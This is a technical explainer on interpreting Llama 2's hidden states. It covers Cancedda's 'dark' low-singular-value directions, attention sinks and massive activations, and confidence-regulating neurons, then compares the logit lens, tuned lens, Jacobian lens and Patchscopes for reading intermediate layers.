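Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark", by analogy with dark matter. Each matrix has its own dark subspace, and the one for W_U has 256 dimensions in the 13B model. With the final RMSNorm gain folded into W_U, a direction can be dark because the rows of W_U have small entries there or because the gain is small.

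### Filtering the hidden states

A model might use dark directions to store information about the text without disturbing its next prediction. Cancedda tested this idea by deleting parts of Llama 2's internal vectors and measuring how much worse its predictions became. He sorted each matrix's directions by singular value, from largest to smallest, into 20 bands of 5% each, and built several kinds of filter.

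| Filter | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| Φ | The first k bands of W_U, or of W_E |
| Ψ | Everything except the part that falls in the last bands of both matrices |
| Ω | The first k bands of W_U, plus band 20 |
| Random | The same number of random perpendicular directions, for comparison |

The test texts were 405 English web prompts with 13,268 tokens in total. The filters were applied either to the output of one MLP block or to the whole residual stream after one layer. The measure was the loss, the average negative log probability of the actual next token.

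In the 13B model, filtering the MLP outputs of layers 1 and 4 (L0 and L3 in his numbering) had far more effect than filtering those of any other layer. For layer 4, the loss stayed poor until the filter also kept the last 5% of directions, whether the bands came from W_U or W_E. This MLP's essential output is therefore in directions that both matrices read weakly.

At layer 1, by contrast, the loss with W_E's bands stayed around 9 until the filter kept about 90% of the directions (a uniform guess over the vocabulary would score 10.4). With W_U's bands, the loss fell steadily from about 40% onwards. So the first MLP already writes mostly in directions that W_E reads weakly and W_U reads more strongly. If Llama 2's hidden states shift gradually from W_E's directions to W_U's, the shift starts earlier than the flat readings suggest.

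When the whole residual stream was filtered, removing only the directions dark to both matrices did more damage than removing random directions, up to about layer 21 to 26.

### What the dark directions are for

Two further experiments tested the first token separately from the others. In one, Cancedda replaced the filtered part of each state with the corresponding part from another text, at the same position and layer, instead of deleting it. The first token is always BOS, which has the same state in every text, so the swap changed every position except the first. The loss no longer dropped sharply when he left the last 5% of directions untouched. In the other, he filtered only the first token's state, and the sharp drop returned.

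Cancedda concluded that the main role of the dark subspace is to make attention sinks work. The evidence for this is good in the early and middle layers, where the damage comes mostly from one token. At the end of the network, dark directions also affect predictions directly, and the evidence doesn't rule out other roles.

Further support comes from the Ω filters, which always keep band 20. After layer 13 of the 13B model, removing 25% of the directions this way (1,280 of 5,120) raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74. That increase is modest for so large a deletion, but not negligible. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity rises from 11.8 to 15.5. Cancedda found the same general pattern in the other two model sizes, and in the 13B model on 117 samples of code.

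The 13B model's continuations of a prompt about flights to watch grizzly bears in Alaska show the difference. Each filter removed directions from the stream after layer 4, with a nominal setting of 90% kept. Without the part dark to both matrices, the model produced strings of letters and numbers. With random directions removed, it kept repeating a question about the most beautiful thing that has ever been. With the Ω filter, it wrote a sensible paragraph about the size and strength of grizzly bears. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens, which would explain why the filtered models often repeat themselves.

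### The first token's sink vector

In the 13B model, the MLP of layer 4 adds a very long vector to the first token's state. This vector lies almost entirely in directions to which W_U gives little weight. It stays in the state until the last few layers, where MLP and attention blocks replace it with the model's prediction for the beginning of a text.

The 7B model does this in one step too. In the 70B model, two MLP blocks build the vector, which is dark to W_U but not to W_E. The layers match those where Sun and colleagues first saw massive activations:

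| Model | MLP blocks that write the sink vector | Massive activations first appear after |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | layer 2 | layer 2 |
| 13B | layer 4 | layer 4 |
| 70B | layers 3 and 9 | layer 9 |

The vector that layer 3 of the 70B model writes may be too short to count as a massive activation. Sun's table contains wrong dimensions, but the match at layer 9 also makes their figure for this model more believable.

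The published numbers make it very likely that the two are the same vector, though no direct comparison has turned up. Cancedda's paper and Sun's appeared in the same month, and Cancedda's doesn't mention massive activations. In the 7B model, the larger pair of massive activations makes up nearly all of the squared length of its token's state. The rest of the state is short by comparison, so if the state is almost completely dark, the combination of the two massive coordinates must be dark as well.

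This inference combines results from slightly different set-ups. Sun and colleagues mostly ran the models without BOS and Cancedda ran them with it, although the massive activations move to BOS when it is present. Cancedda also shows the lengths only in plots, and the detailed plot is for the 13B model. Anyone with the weights could test the inference directly by projecting the massive coordinates onto the dark subspace.

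*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) discusses "super weights", individual weights that produce large, persistent activations. Llama 2 7B's super weight is in row 2533 of an early MLP's down matrix, so it writes to coordinate 2533, one of the two massive coordinates. The paper calls this the "first" MLP, which is the layer-2 MLP that Cancedda identified if "first" means number 1 in a count from 0.

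### Other matrices read these coordinates weakly too

Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, extended Cancedda's approach to the matrices inside the layers. They studied three Llama-type models with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, and Qwen3 1.7B. For each coordinate, they compared the squared weights a matrix applies to it with the average over all coordinates.

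In the 1.28-billion-parameter model, attention's value matrix gives a typical massive coordinate only a third of the average squared weight at the layer where that weight is lowest. The figure is about 59% for the MLP's gate and up matrices and about 82% for the key matrix. The blocks still write to these coordinates normally. Later layers may leave the huge values uncorrected because their outputs depend only weakly on them.

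The order makes sense for an attention sink, because heads have to recognise the sink by its key but should copy little from it through its value. On a second measure, however, the key matrix also tends strongly to read massive coordinates weakly, which complicates this explanation.

The paper's term "read-blindness" is too strong, because the matrix still reads these directions at a third of the average. The paper also counts any coordinate above five times the median, while Sun and colleagues required about a thousand times. Its main analysis doesn't include W_U, so it supports Cancedda's general picture but doesn't answer the question about the two vectors.

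### Dark to W_U, but counted by RMSNorm

RMSNorm divides a hidden state by a number that depends on its full length, including any component that W_U maps to nearly zero. If that component is large, it can therefore shrink the logits and flatten the distribution over tokens without favoring any particular token.

The tick-tock model gives a small example of this. Its final state, (2, 0, 0, 2), gives "tock" a probability of 94%. If the first coordinate, left over from "tick", were 200 instead of 2, W_U would still give it zero weight, but RMSNorm would shrink the last coordinate to 0.02, and the probability of "tock" would fall to 51%.

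For Llama 2, let h = u + s, where s is the part of the state in the dark subspace and u is everything else. The two are perpendicular. If W_U ignored s completely, the logits would be

$$z(h) \approx \frac{z(u)}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

Cancedda calls r the U-dark ratio. The next table applies the formula to a state whose visible part alone would give "flower" a logit of 11.5, and so a probability of one half. The background from other tokens stays fixed in the first two rows, as in the earlier estimates.

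| State | r | Logit of "flower" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.23 | 11.2 | 43% |
| Upper limit of the average over all tokens, 13B | 0.75 | 9.2 | 9% |
| Token with the larger massive pair, 7B | about 69 | 0.17 | 0.004% |

In the last row, we assume that the massive pair is entirely dark. The loss of scale is the same as in the earlier calculation from the two coordinates, but this assumption also explains why nothing striking replaces "flower". If a vector of that length pointed along some token's row of W_U, the lens would give that token a high probability in every text.

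The effect is much smaller at ordinary positions. Cancedda reports that the average ratio in the 13B model stays below 0.75 at every layer. That could still lower a prediction's probability noticeably, but even at 9% the predicted word would have almost 3,000 times the uniform probability and be easy to find. Dark directions therefore can't explain the near-uniform early readings at the last token of Wendler's prompts, unless the ratio there is far above average.

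### Neurons that lower the model's confidence

Llama 2 also seems to use this effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies individual neurons in the last MLP block, which are single entries of the block's internal vector. Some have large output weights but hardly change any token's score directly. In Llama 2 7B, these neurons write mostly into the 1% of directions that W_U reads most weakly.

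To find out how "entropy neurons" work, the researchers replaced a neuron's activity with its average value and measured the change in loss. They then repeated the test while keeping the final normalisation's divisor at its original value. If a neuron acts by changing the length of the state, most of its effect should disappear in the second test. About 80% of the effect depended on the divisor in Llama 2 7B, compared with only about 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

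The strongest such neuron in Llama 2 7B is neuron 3228 of layer 32. When the researchers capped its activity at its average, the model became more confident. The loss fell on correct predictions and rose on incorrect ones, so the neuron's activity limits the loss from confident mistakes.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) provides a cleaner test, using versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. In the original GPT-2 Medium, disabling three such neurons lowered entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, disabling them changed neither entropy nor loss.

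These results are strong evidence that a dark vector can flatten Llama 2's output through the final RMSNorm. They concern the last layer, so they don't explain the flat early readings. They do suggest a different error, in which a reading taken shortly before layer 32 looks more confident than the model's actual output because these neurons haven't yet acted.

### Other tokens that attract attention

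Besides the first token, a few others in each text receive attention from many later positions and appear as bright bars in a plot of the attention weights. Cancedda suspected they were extra sinks with the same kind of hidden state as BOS.

To test this in the 13B model, he selected tokens whose average received attention was above 0.018 and whose variance was below 0.01. He chose these limits by hand to match the visible bars, and left out BOS, the last four tokens of each text, and layers 1 to 4. This gave 12,236 token-layer combinations, 3% of the total.

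From about layer 14, these tokens' dark ratio rises well above that of other tokens. But their states have a cosine similarity near zero with the BOS state, like those of ordinary tokens, so they seem to use different dark directions from BOS. Cancedda left open whether these tokens are also sinks or have some other function.

The choice of model may explain part of this result. In the 13B model, only the first token has massive activations, so no other token should have its vector. In the 7B model, the first full stop or newline also has them, so at least one bar would probably match in the same test.

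LLaVA-1.5, a family of models that add image input to models derived from Llama 2, is closer to what Cancedda expected. *See What You Are Told* (2025) reports that some parts of an image attract a lot of attention and have massive activations in the same coordinates as BOS, which in the 13B version are still 2100 and 4743. A 13B model can therefore have this kind of sink at later positions, but we can't conclude from this what the bars in Cancedda's texts are.

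A large dark ratio reduces the visible logits whether or not the bars are sinks, so in the second half of the network the lens should give flatter readings at these tokens than at their neighbours.

### How dark is dark?

The weakest 5% of directions still have some effect on the logits. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined the same band in ten models, including Llama 3.1 8B but not Llama 2. The mean squared singular value in the band was 31% to 41% of the average over all directions.

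If Llama 2's values are similar, a state entirely in an average part of its dark subspace would give logits with a standard deviation of about 0.9, compared with 1.52 for a random direction. (This again uses the row length from the 70B model.) The state's reading would have an entropy of about 14.4 bits, instead of 13.3. So the first token's reading should be very flat but not perfectly uniform.

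At the model's final output, these directions matter more than their singular values suggest. Xu replaced the part of the final hidden state in the dark band with its average over many texts. This changed the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but the average change in the predicted probabilities was usually several times as large. In Xu's example, "cup" and "glass" are both likely after "She poured the milk into the". A small change in the difference between their logits can determine which is more likely, and the dark band contains an unusually large share of the differences between such leading candidates.

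Xu mentions earlier studies in which removing the band hardly affected the top-ranked tokens or task accuracy. When Xu repeated one of these removals in Llama 3.1 8B, the top token stayed first in only 47% of texts, compared with 68% after random removals of the same length. But a tenth of the texts account for most of the effect on the loss, and the typical text shows almost none.

The large effect also depends on the prediction being concentrated on a few tokens. When Xu made the probabilities much more uniform, changes in the dark band had only 9% to 30% of the effect of random changes. Llama 2's early readings are already nearly uniform, so the lens is especially poor at showing information in the dark band at that stage, even if the same directions help to choose between two words at the end.

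## The tuned lens: a learned correction for each layer

The logit lens decodes every hidden state as if it came from the last layer. Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It first converts the state using a matrix and a constant vector, which are trained for that layer and correct different errors.

### A constant for the missing layers

The logit lens sets the later layers' additions to zero, which Belrose and colleagues call a somewhat arbitrary choice. Those layers may add much the same vector to every state, whatever the text, and the model can come to depend on it. Their first change is to put a learned constant $b_\ell$ in place of the missing additions:

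$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

To measure the error that such a constant should remove, they averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions and did the same for the model's final output. They then computed the KL divergence between the two averages:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \log_2\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here p is the model's average and q is the lens's, and the result is called the lens's bias. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even with the model's last layer kept as part of the lens. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

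We can use token counts to estimate the minimum bias of a lens that always gives uniform readings for Llama 2. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tokenized the English Wikipedia for four models, including Llama 2 7B. The ten most common tokens make up about 24% of the text, the next 90 about 18%, the next 900 about 19%, and all the rest about 39%. If the tokens within each group were equally common, the entropy would be 11.6 bits, and the real entropy is lower. A uniform reading has an entropy of 14.97 bits, so the lens would have a bias of at least 14.97 − 11.6, or about 3.4 bits, assuming that the model's average output matches these frequencies.

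Adding a constant vector can easily remove this error in Llama 2, because one direction of W_U closely tracks how common each token is. A vector along that direction makes common tokens more likely without using any information about the text.

### A matrix for the changed coordinates

The second source of error is that different layers may represent the same information in different directions. Belrose and colleagues looked for this in Pythia 12B by computing each layer's covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Two outlier coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison. With those two removed, the matrices become steadily less similar the farther apart the layers are. The last layer often differs sharply from the ones before it, which is especially bad for a lens that treats every state as if it came from the last layer.

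The full tuned lens therefore multiplies the state by a learned matrix $A_\ell$ as well:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

In principle, this formula can correct most of the distortions in Llama 2:

| Source of distortion | Possible correction |
|---|---|
| Early states lack token frequencies | b supplies them |
| W_E and W_U use different directions | A maps one set onto the other |
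| The final gain suits last-layer states | A rescales coordinates in advance |
| W_U reads some directions weakly | A moves their content to directions W_U reads strongly |
| Massive activations at a few positions | A shrinks the massive coordinates |

The tick-tock model with separate matrices shows how the tuned lens's constant and matrix work. After the input "tick", the state before the layers is (2, 0, 0, 0), and the logit lens gives 50% to each token. The layers add (0, 0, 0, 2) after "tick" and (0, 0, 2, 0) after "tock", so they add (0, 0, 1, 1) on average. Adding this average as the constant leaves the reading at 50% each, which is how often each token occurs. A matrix can keep the state and also copy its first coordinate to the fourth and its second to the third. This turns (2, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 0, 0, 2), the model's final state, and the reading becomes 94% "tock".

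The main worry about the tuned lens is that it can give a correct reading before any layer has run, as it does here. The state contained only "tick", and the lens supplied the rule that "tock" comes next. A lens for Llama 2's $h_0$ could similarly learn which tokens tend to follow which, so a sensible early reading may come more from the lens's training than from the model's layers.

### Training

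The model itself stays frozen. For each layer, training adjusts A and b to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the lens's:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell))\big]$$

The lens is trained to match the model's output, because a lens trained to predict the actual next token in the text could learn to make predictions that the model itself doesn't make.

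Each matrix starts as the identity. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, 65.5 million in total. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a learning rate that started at 1.0 and fell linearly, and a weight decay of 0.001. They trained on the validation set of the model's pretraining data where they could get it. A full set of lenses took under an hour to train on eight A40 GPUs.

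Keeping W_U fixed saves a lot of training. For Llama 2 7B, each layer's matrix A has 16.8 million entries, while a new output matrix would have 131 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that learning new output matrices took many more steps and often gave worse predictions.

### Tests on other models

The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B, and its predictions had much lower perplexity across the models that Belrose and colleagues tested. Its training should lower perplexity, so tests of other properties are more informative.

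One test was to apply the lens trained for one layer of Pythia 12B to the states of another. The resulting increase in loss, called the transfer penalty, was small for nearby layers and larger where the layers' covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity). Lenses trained on layers with the two outlier coordinates did worse on layers without them than the other way round. Perhaps these lenses had learned to use the outliers as constants, which the other layers lacked.

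Two further tests checked whether the lens and the model depend on the same parts of the hidden state. Belrose and colleagues first searched for the directions whose removal changes the tuned lens's output most. To remove a direction, they set the state's component along it to its average value. They then removed each direction from the model's hidden state and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction mattered a lot to the lens but little to the model.

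The other test measured whether such changes push both outputs towards the same tokens. At each layer of Pythia 160M, the researchers took the hidden state's components along the ten most influential directions and replaced them with those from another text. The resulting changes in the lens's and the model's probabilities agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

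These tests make it unlikely that the lens relies on features the model doesn't use. But they don't show that the lens uses a feature the same way the later layers do. Agreement was also weakest in the early layers, where correction matters most for Llama 2.

### Lenses for Llama 2

The ​model closest to Llama 2 in the original paper is its predecessor, LLaMA 13B. Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They then applied LLaMA's corrections to Vicuna, using Vicuna's own W_U. On ordinary text, the transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than Vicuna's own lens. This could exceed one bit per token, since a token is usually several bytes long. On conversations with an assistant, they found no significant difference between the two lenses.

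A lens trained on the base version of Llama 2 would therefore probably work on the chat version, but AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens* collection on Hugging Face has separate lenses for the base and chat versions of the 7B and 13B models. In May 2025 it had none for the 70B model, which Wendler and colleagues analysed most closely.

levmckinney's upload *Llama 2 7b* contains one lens for the base model and two for the chat model, without any accuracy figures. Each file takes up 2.148 gigabytes, which matches 32 matrices and 32 constants stored as 32-bit numbers. That is 537 million trained numbers, about 8% as many as in the model. The 32 corrections presumably cover $h_0$ to $h_{31}$, since $h_{32}$ needs none.

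All three configuration files list the same hash, a kind of fingerprint, for W_U. Fine-tuning normally changes W_U at least slightly, so the base and chat models should have different hashes. The hash may be faulty, but it is sensible to check which W_U each lens belongs to before comparing base and chat readings.

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues tested part of what the released lens for Llama 2 7B shows. They gave the model multiple-choice questions with the options A to D, and looked for the first layer at which these four letters were the lens's top four predictions. They also took a different task, where the answer was "positive" or "negative", and copied the hidden state at its answer position into the multiple-choice prompt. When they copied a state from an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but from some later layer on, it answered "positive" or "negative". This switch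 happened at about the layer the lens had indicated in Llama 2 7B, GPT2-XL and Pythia-6.9B, but not in Llama 3 8B.

This is good evidence that the lens can locate a real change in Llama 2's middle layers. But the evidence concerns the type of answer and doesn't test whether the lens can recover the right letter.

### Fitting the last hidden state instead

Another way to choose A and b is to bring the converted state as close as possible to the model's last hidden state:

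$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell - h_L\rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the result needn't depend on a learning rate or on when training stops. But squared distance counts all directions equally, including those that W_U hardly reads. It also counts the length of the state, which RMSNorm discards. KL divergence counts only differences that change the probabilities, and these are what the lens displays. (Belrose and colleagues mention a relatively similar method that Din and colleagues published at the same time, but leave the comparison to future work.)

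Attention sinks could make a least-squares fit much harder in Llama 2. This is an inference from measurements of the 7B model, as no direct test has turned up. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the two sink states have lengths of about 3,044 and 933. If the other 2,046 states each have the average length of 44.3, the two sinks make up 72% of the total squared length but only 0.1% of the positions.

The exact solution can handle this fairly well because the sink states all point in nearly the same direction, and the model has cancelled their massive activations by the last layer. The matrix only has to shrink that one direction, so ordinary positions lose little more than their component along it, which is one dimension out of 4,096.

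Gradient descent would work much less well, because its steps have to be small enough for the sink direction, where the average squared component is about 4,950. The average is about 0.5 in other directions, so gradient descent would learn those roughly 10,000 times more slowly. Leaving the sinks out of the fit would solve this problem, but the matrix would then not be trained to shrink the massive coordinates. The lens's output at the sinks would therefore be meaningless and should be left out too.

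KL training largely avoids the problem because RMSNorm comes after the correction. When A is still the identity, a position's effect on the gradient of A scales with the state's length divided by its root mean square. This ratio is $\sqrt{d}$ for every state, so a sink counts about as much as any other position. But the sinks then contribute only about 0.1% of the loss, so a tuned lens could be accurate on average and still give poor readings at the first token.

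### Frequent words in the early layers

With a tuned lens, the early layers mostly give very common tokens. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues gave four models Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most common tokens ranked first in more than 75% of the lens's readings, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer. Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and GPT2-XL showed a similar pattern. The researchers conclude that models start with statistical guesses, which later layers refine.

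The lens could produce this pattern without any guess in the hidden state. Suppose a state contains nothing useful about the next token, so that the lens can only give the same distribution q for every text. Its training loss would then be

$$\mathbb{E}[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)] = \mathbb{E}[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)] + D_{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the model's final distributions. Only the second term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals $\bar p$. The best constant reading is therefore the average frequency of each token, with the most common token first. On the estimate above, its entropy in Llama 2 would be below 11.6 bits, so a tuned reading of 11 bits is no sign of information about the text.

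*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar result in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity. Removing the tuned lens's constant, which is the same for every input, made its readings nearly the same as the logit lens's, so its advantage in those layers came from the constant. Short training might be part of the reason the matrix was so close to the identity, since a matrix that starts there can stay close to it if training ends too soon.

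Gupta, Yeung and colleagues ran two controls to test whether the lens itself causes the pattern, and they show results only for Pythia-6.9B. The first compared each token's average probability in the tuned lens with its average in the final output, and the two matched. This shows that the lens doesn't exaggerate common tokens, but a lens that always returned $\bar p$ would also pass this test perfectly.

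In the second, stronger control, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers. If the lens had learned each token's frequency separately, "the" should have almost disappeared from the top predictions. Its persistence would make sense if Pythia's W_U also has a direction that tracks frequency, because raising the other common tokens along that direction would raise "the" as well.

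The lens has to predict average word frequencies only where the hidden state contains nothing more useful. The loss could therefore explain why common words dominate only the early layers, contrary to their further argument that its effect should appear at every layer.

For Llama 2, the frequencies seem more likely to come from the tuned lens, since the logit lens's early readings hardly favor any token. A simple control would be to apply the tuned lens for layer 5 to hidden states from unrelated texts. If its predictions got no worse, its readings at that layer would contain no information about the text.

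The same problem affects the finding that, in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, function words reach the top rank around layer 5 and nouns and verbs around layer 20. A lens that always ranked "the" first would be right at layer 1 whenever the model's final prediction was "the".

### Readings that skip to the answer

Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it might skip Llama 2's English phase. Gurnee and colleagues observed such skipping in Sonnet 4.5. On one prompt, the model reaches the answer "red" by way of "Mars". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. On a multilingual prompt, the logit lens showed "big" or "large" before the answer, while the tuned lens went straight to the answer. The intermediate words sometimes appeared lower in the tuned lens's ranking.

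The tuned lens can show what the model is likely to predict even if the model hasn't computed that prediction yet, because some intermediate states are strongly associated with certain outputs. If states that represent Mars are usually followed by "red" in the training text, a lens trained to match the model's final output learns to translate those states into "red".

Although the tuned lens is fitted over millions of tokens, its prediction at an earlier layer can still differ from the model's final answer on unusual prompts. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models classification tasks with worked examples that had wrong answers, which led the models to answer at chance level. The tuned lens was most accurate at an early layer, and its accuracy fell to chance by the last one.

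Whether a tuned lens would hide Llama 2's English phase also depends on its training text. As He and colleagues found, a lens fitted on English text and one fitted on Chinese text can give different readings of the same state. Mostly English text would contain few examples in which the concept of a flower leads to 花, so a lens fitted on it might show "flower" for more layers than expected. Either way, the reading would partly reflect the choice of text, and Wendler and colleagues were right to avoid that.

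The tuned lens will also miss other information because its affine map, a matrix plus a constant, is much simpler than the layers it replaces. The map can't move information between positions or carry out the nonlinear steps of the MLP blocks. Its training target is the next token, so it isn't trained to show the whole current word that Kaplan and colleagues found in Llama 2's early layers using W_E.

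Such a simple map may work because most layers change the prediction gradually. Belrose and colleagues removed each of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers in turn, and only removing the first did serious damage. At every layer, the vector that the layer added pointed slightly in a direction that reduces the loss at least 95% of the time. But a model that still works without any one later layer may need most of them, and at layer 5 of Llama 2 7B the lens has to approximate the combined effect of the 27 remaining layers.

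### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built a lens that doesn't learn to predict the output. Their Jacobian lens asks how a small change in a hidden state would affect the final states at the same position and all later ones. A Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, one for each pair of coordinates. They average it over positions and prompts, then use the result in place of the later layers:

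$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here t is the position of the hidden state and t′ is the position of the final state it affects. If J is the identity, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. It has no added constant, so it can't supply average token frequencies the way the tuned lens does.

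| Lens | State passed to the final normalisation | What determines the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | nothing |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | the model's final probabilities |
| Least-squares lens | Ah + b | the model's last hidden state |
| Jacobian lens | Jh | the average effect of small changes |

The researchers used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens for the Jacobian lens, though ten were enough to beat the tuned and logit lenses. On six sets of prompts where they knew an intermediate concept in advance, the Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably and the tuned lens least reliably. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the concept also changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the tuned or logit lens's direction.

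The order was reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. The tuned lens is therefore the better choice for measuring how early Llama 2's output becomes predictable, and the Jacobian lens is better for finding intermediate concepts.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference between a regression and the Jacobian in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A regression picks up whatever usually accompanies a state, including concepts that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a very small change to the state, which leaves the later computation almost as it was, so it picks up more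 of what the state already contains. Nanda describes the tuned lens as a regression between hidden states, which is the least-squares version, but his argument applies to both. He also reproduced the core claims of *Verbalizable Representations* on Qwen 3.6 27B.

Nanda points out that most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage comes from including later positions. In the paper's tests, versions limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. A concept the Jacobian lens shows may therefore be one that could appear in the model's output several tokens later.

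Gurnee and colleagues also found that leaving out the first several tokens of each text when averaging the Jacobians made no meaningful difference. This suggests that sinks don't distort the average in Sonnet 4.5, but it is weak evidence about least squares, where the problem comes from the enormous length of the sinks' hidden-state vectors.

None of these tests used Llama 2. The Hugging Face page *jspace-lenses* has Jacobian matrices for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same width and number of layers as Llama 2 7B. Those matrices won't work on Llama 2, because separately trained models use different coordinates, but the same procedure would work. The earliest layers might still be unreadable, since the Jacobian lens's readings in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers were mostly noise.

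## Patching a hidden state into another prompt

The lenses described so far either skip the model's later layers or replace them with a single matrix chosen by the hidden state's layer. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the model's own later layers to read the hidden state. It takes a hidden state from one run of a model, inserts it into a run on a different prompt, and lets the model continue the text.

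An example in Ghandeharioun and colleagues' conference slides takes the hidden state at "CEO" in a sentence about Amazon's former CEO. The second prompt is "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?", which encourages the model to repeat whatever comes last. When the state from "CEO" replaces the one at the question mark, the model writes "Jeff Bezos".

### The choices that define a Patchscope

On the source side, the researcher chooses a model, a prompt, a position i and a layer $\ell$. On the target side, there is again a model, a prompt, a position $i^*$ and a layer $\ell^*$, plus a mapping f that can change the vector on the way. The second run then goes ahead as usual, except for one replacement:

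$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*} \leftarrow f\big(h_i^{\,\ell}\big)$$

The bar marks a state in the second run. Often both runs use the same model, and f leaves the vector unchanged.

The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases of patching in which the target layer is the last one. Only the final RMSNorm and W_U then act on the patched state, so the target prompt doesn't affect the output.

| Method | Target prompt | Target layer | Mapping f |
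|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | irrelevant | last | none |
| Tuned lens | irrelevant | last | learned matrix and constant |
| Token-identity Patchscope | random tokens, each repeated after an arrow | same as source | none |
| Entity-description Patchscope | names followed by descriptions | same as source | none |

Putting a state back into its own prompt, at its own position and layer, would reproduce the model's output, and the later layers could still use the rest of the original text. A different prompt removes that text, so if the answer still appears, that one state must have been enough for the later layers to produce it.

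Kaplan and colleagues' word-repetition test in Llama 2 7B also patches a hidden state into another prompt, at layer 0. The test recovered whole words from hidden states after layers 5 to 7, where the logit lens shows almost nothing.

Patching avoids several of the lens's problems when the source and target layers match. The next block processes the state with its own gains and matrices, so it doesn't matter that W_E and W_U differ, or that W_U is barely sensitive to some of the state's directions. Massive activations remain a problem because every block also normalises its input.

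### Predicting the next token

Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tested how early a model's next token becomes readable. They used Llama 2 13B, the chat model Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B. They drew 10,000 examples from the Pile, a large collection of English text, to fit the tuned lens and 2,000 to test all the methods. They cut each text off at a random point.

The token-identity prompt contained one to ten random tokens. For each layer, the researchers inserted the state at the last position of the prompt and checked whether the most likely next token matched the one from the original run. They also measured surprisal, the negative log of the probability that the original run gave to the method's top token.

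From layer 10 upwards, patching beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models. The paper reports a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22 but doesn't specify whether this is relative or in percentage points. In the first ten layers, all the methods did badly. Patching did about as well as the logit lens, and the tuned lens did slightly better.

Both measures depend only on the top token, so a nearly uniform reading can still score well if the right token is narrowly first. The logit lens scored poorly in early layers because its top token was usually wrong, which flatness alone wouldn't cause. In the 13B model, layers 10 to 20 are in the half where Wendler and colleagues got flat readings, so patching evidently recovers some predictions there that the logit lens misses.

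The early failure is harder to interpret, partly because of the prompt. In "hello->hello; ?", the pattern puts an arrow after the last token. If a state from layer 3 mostly represents the current word, the model might identify that word correctly and output an arrow, which would count as an error. Later states already point towards the next token, and the remaining layers may just preserve that prediction. Early states may also fail because the prediction has not yet reached the last position, as in Dumas and colleagues' translation prompts.

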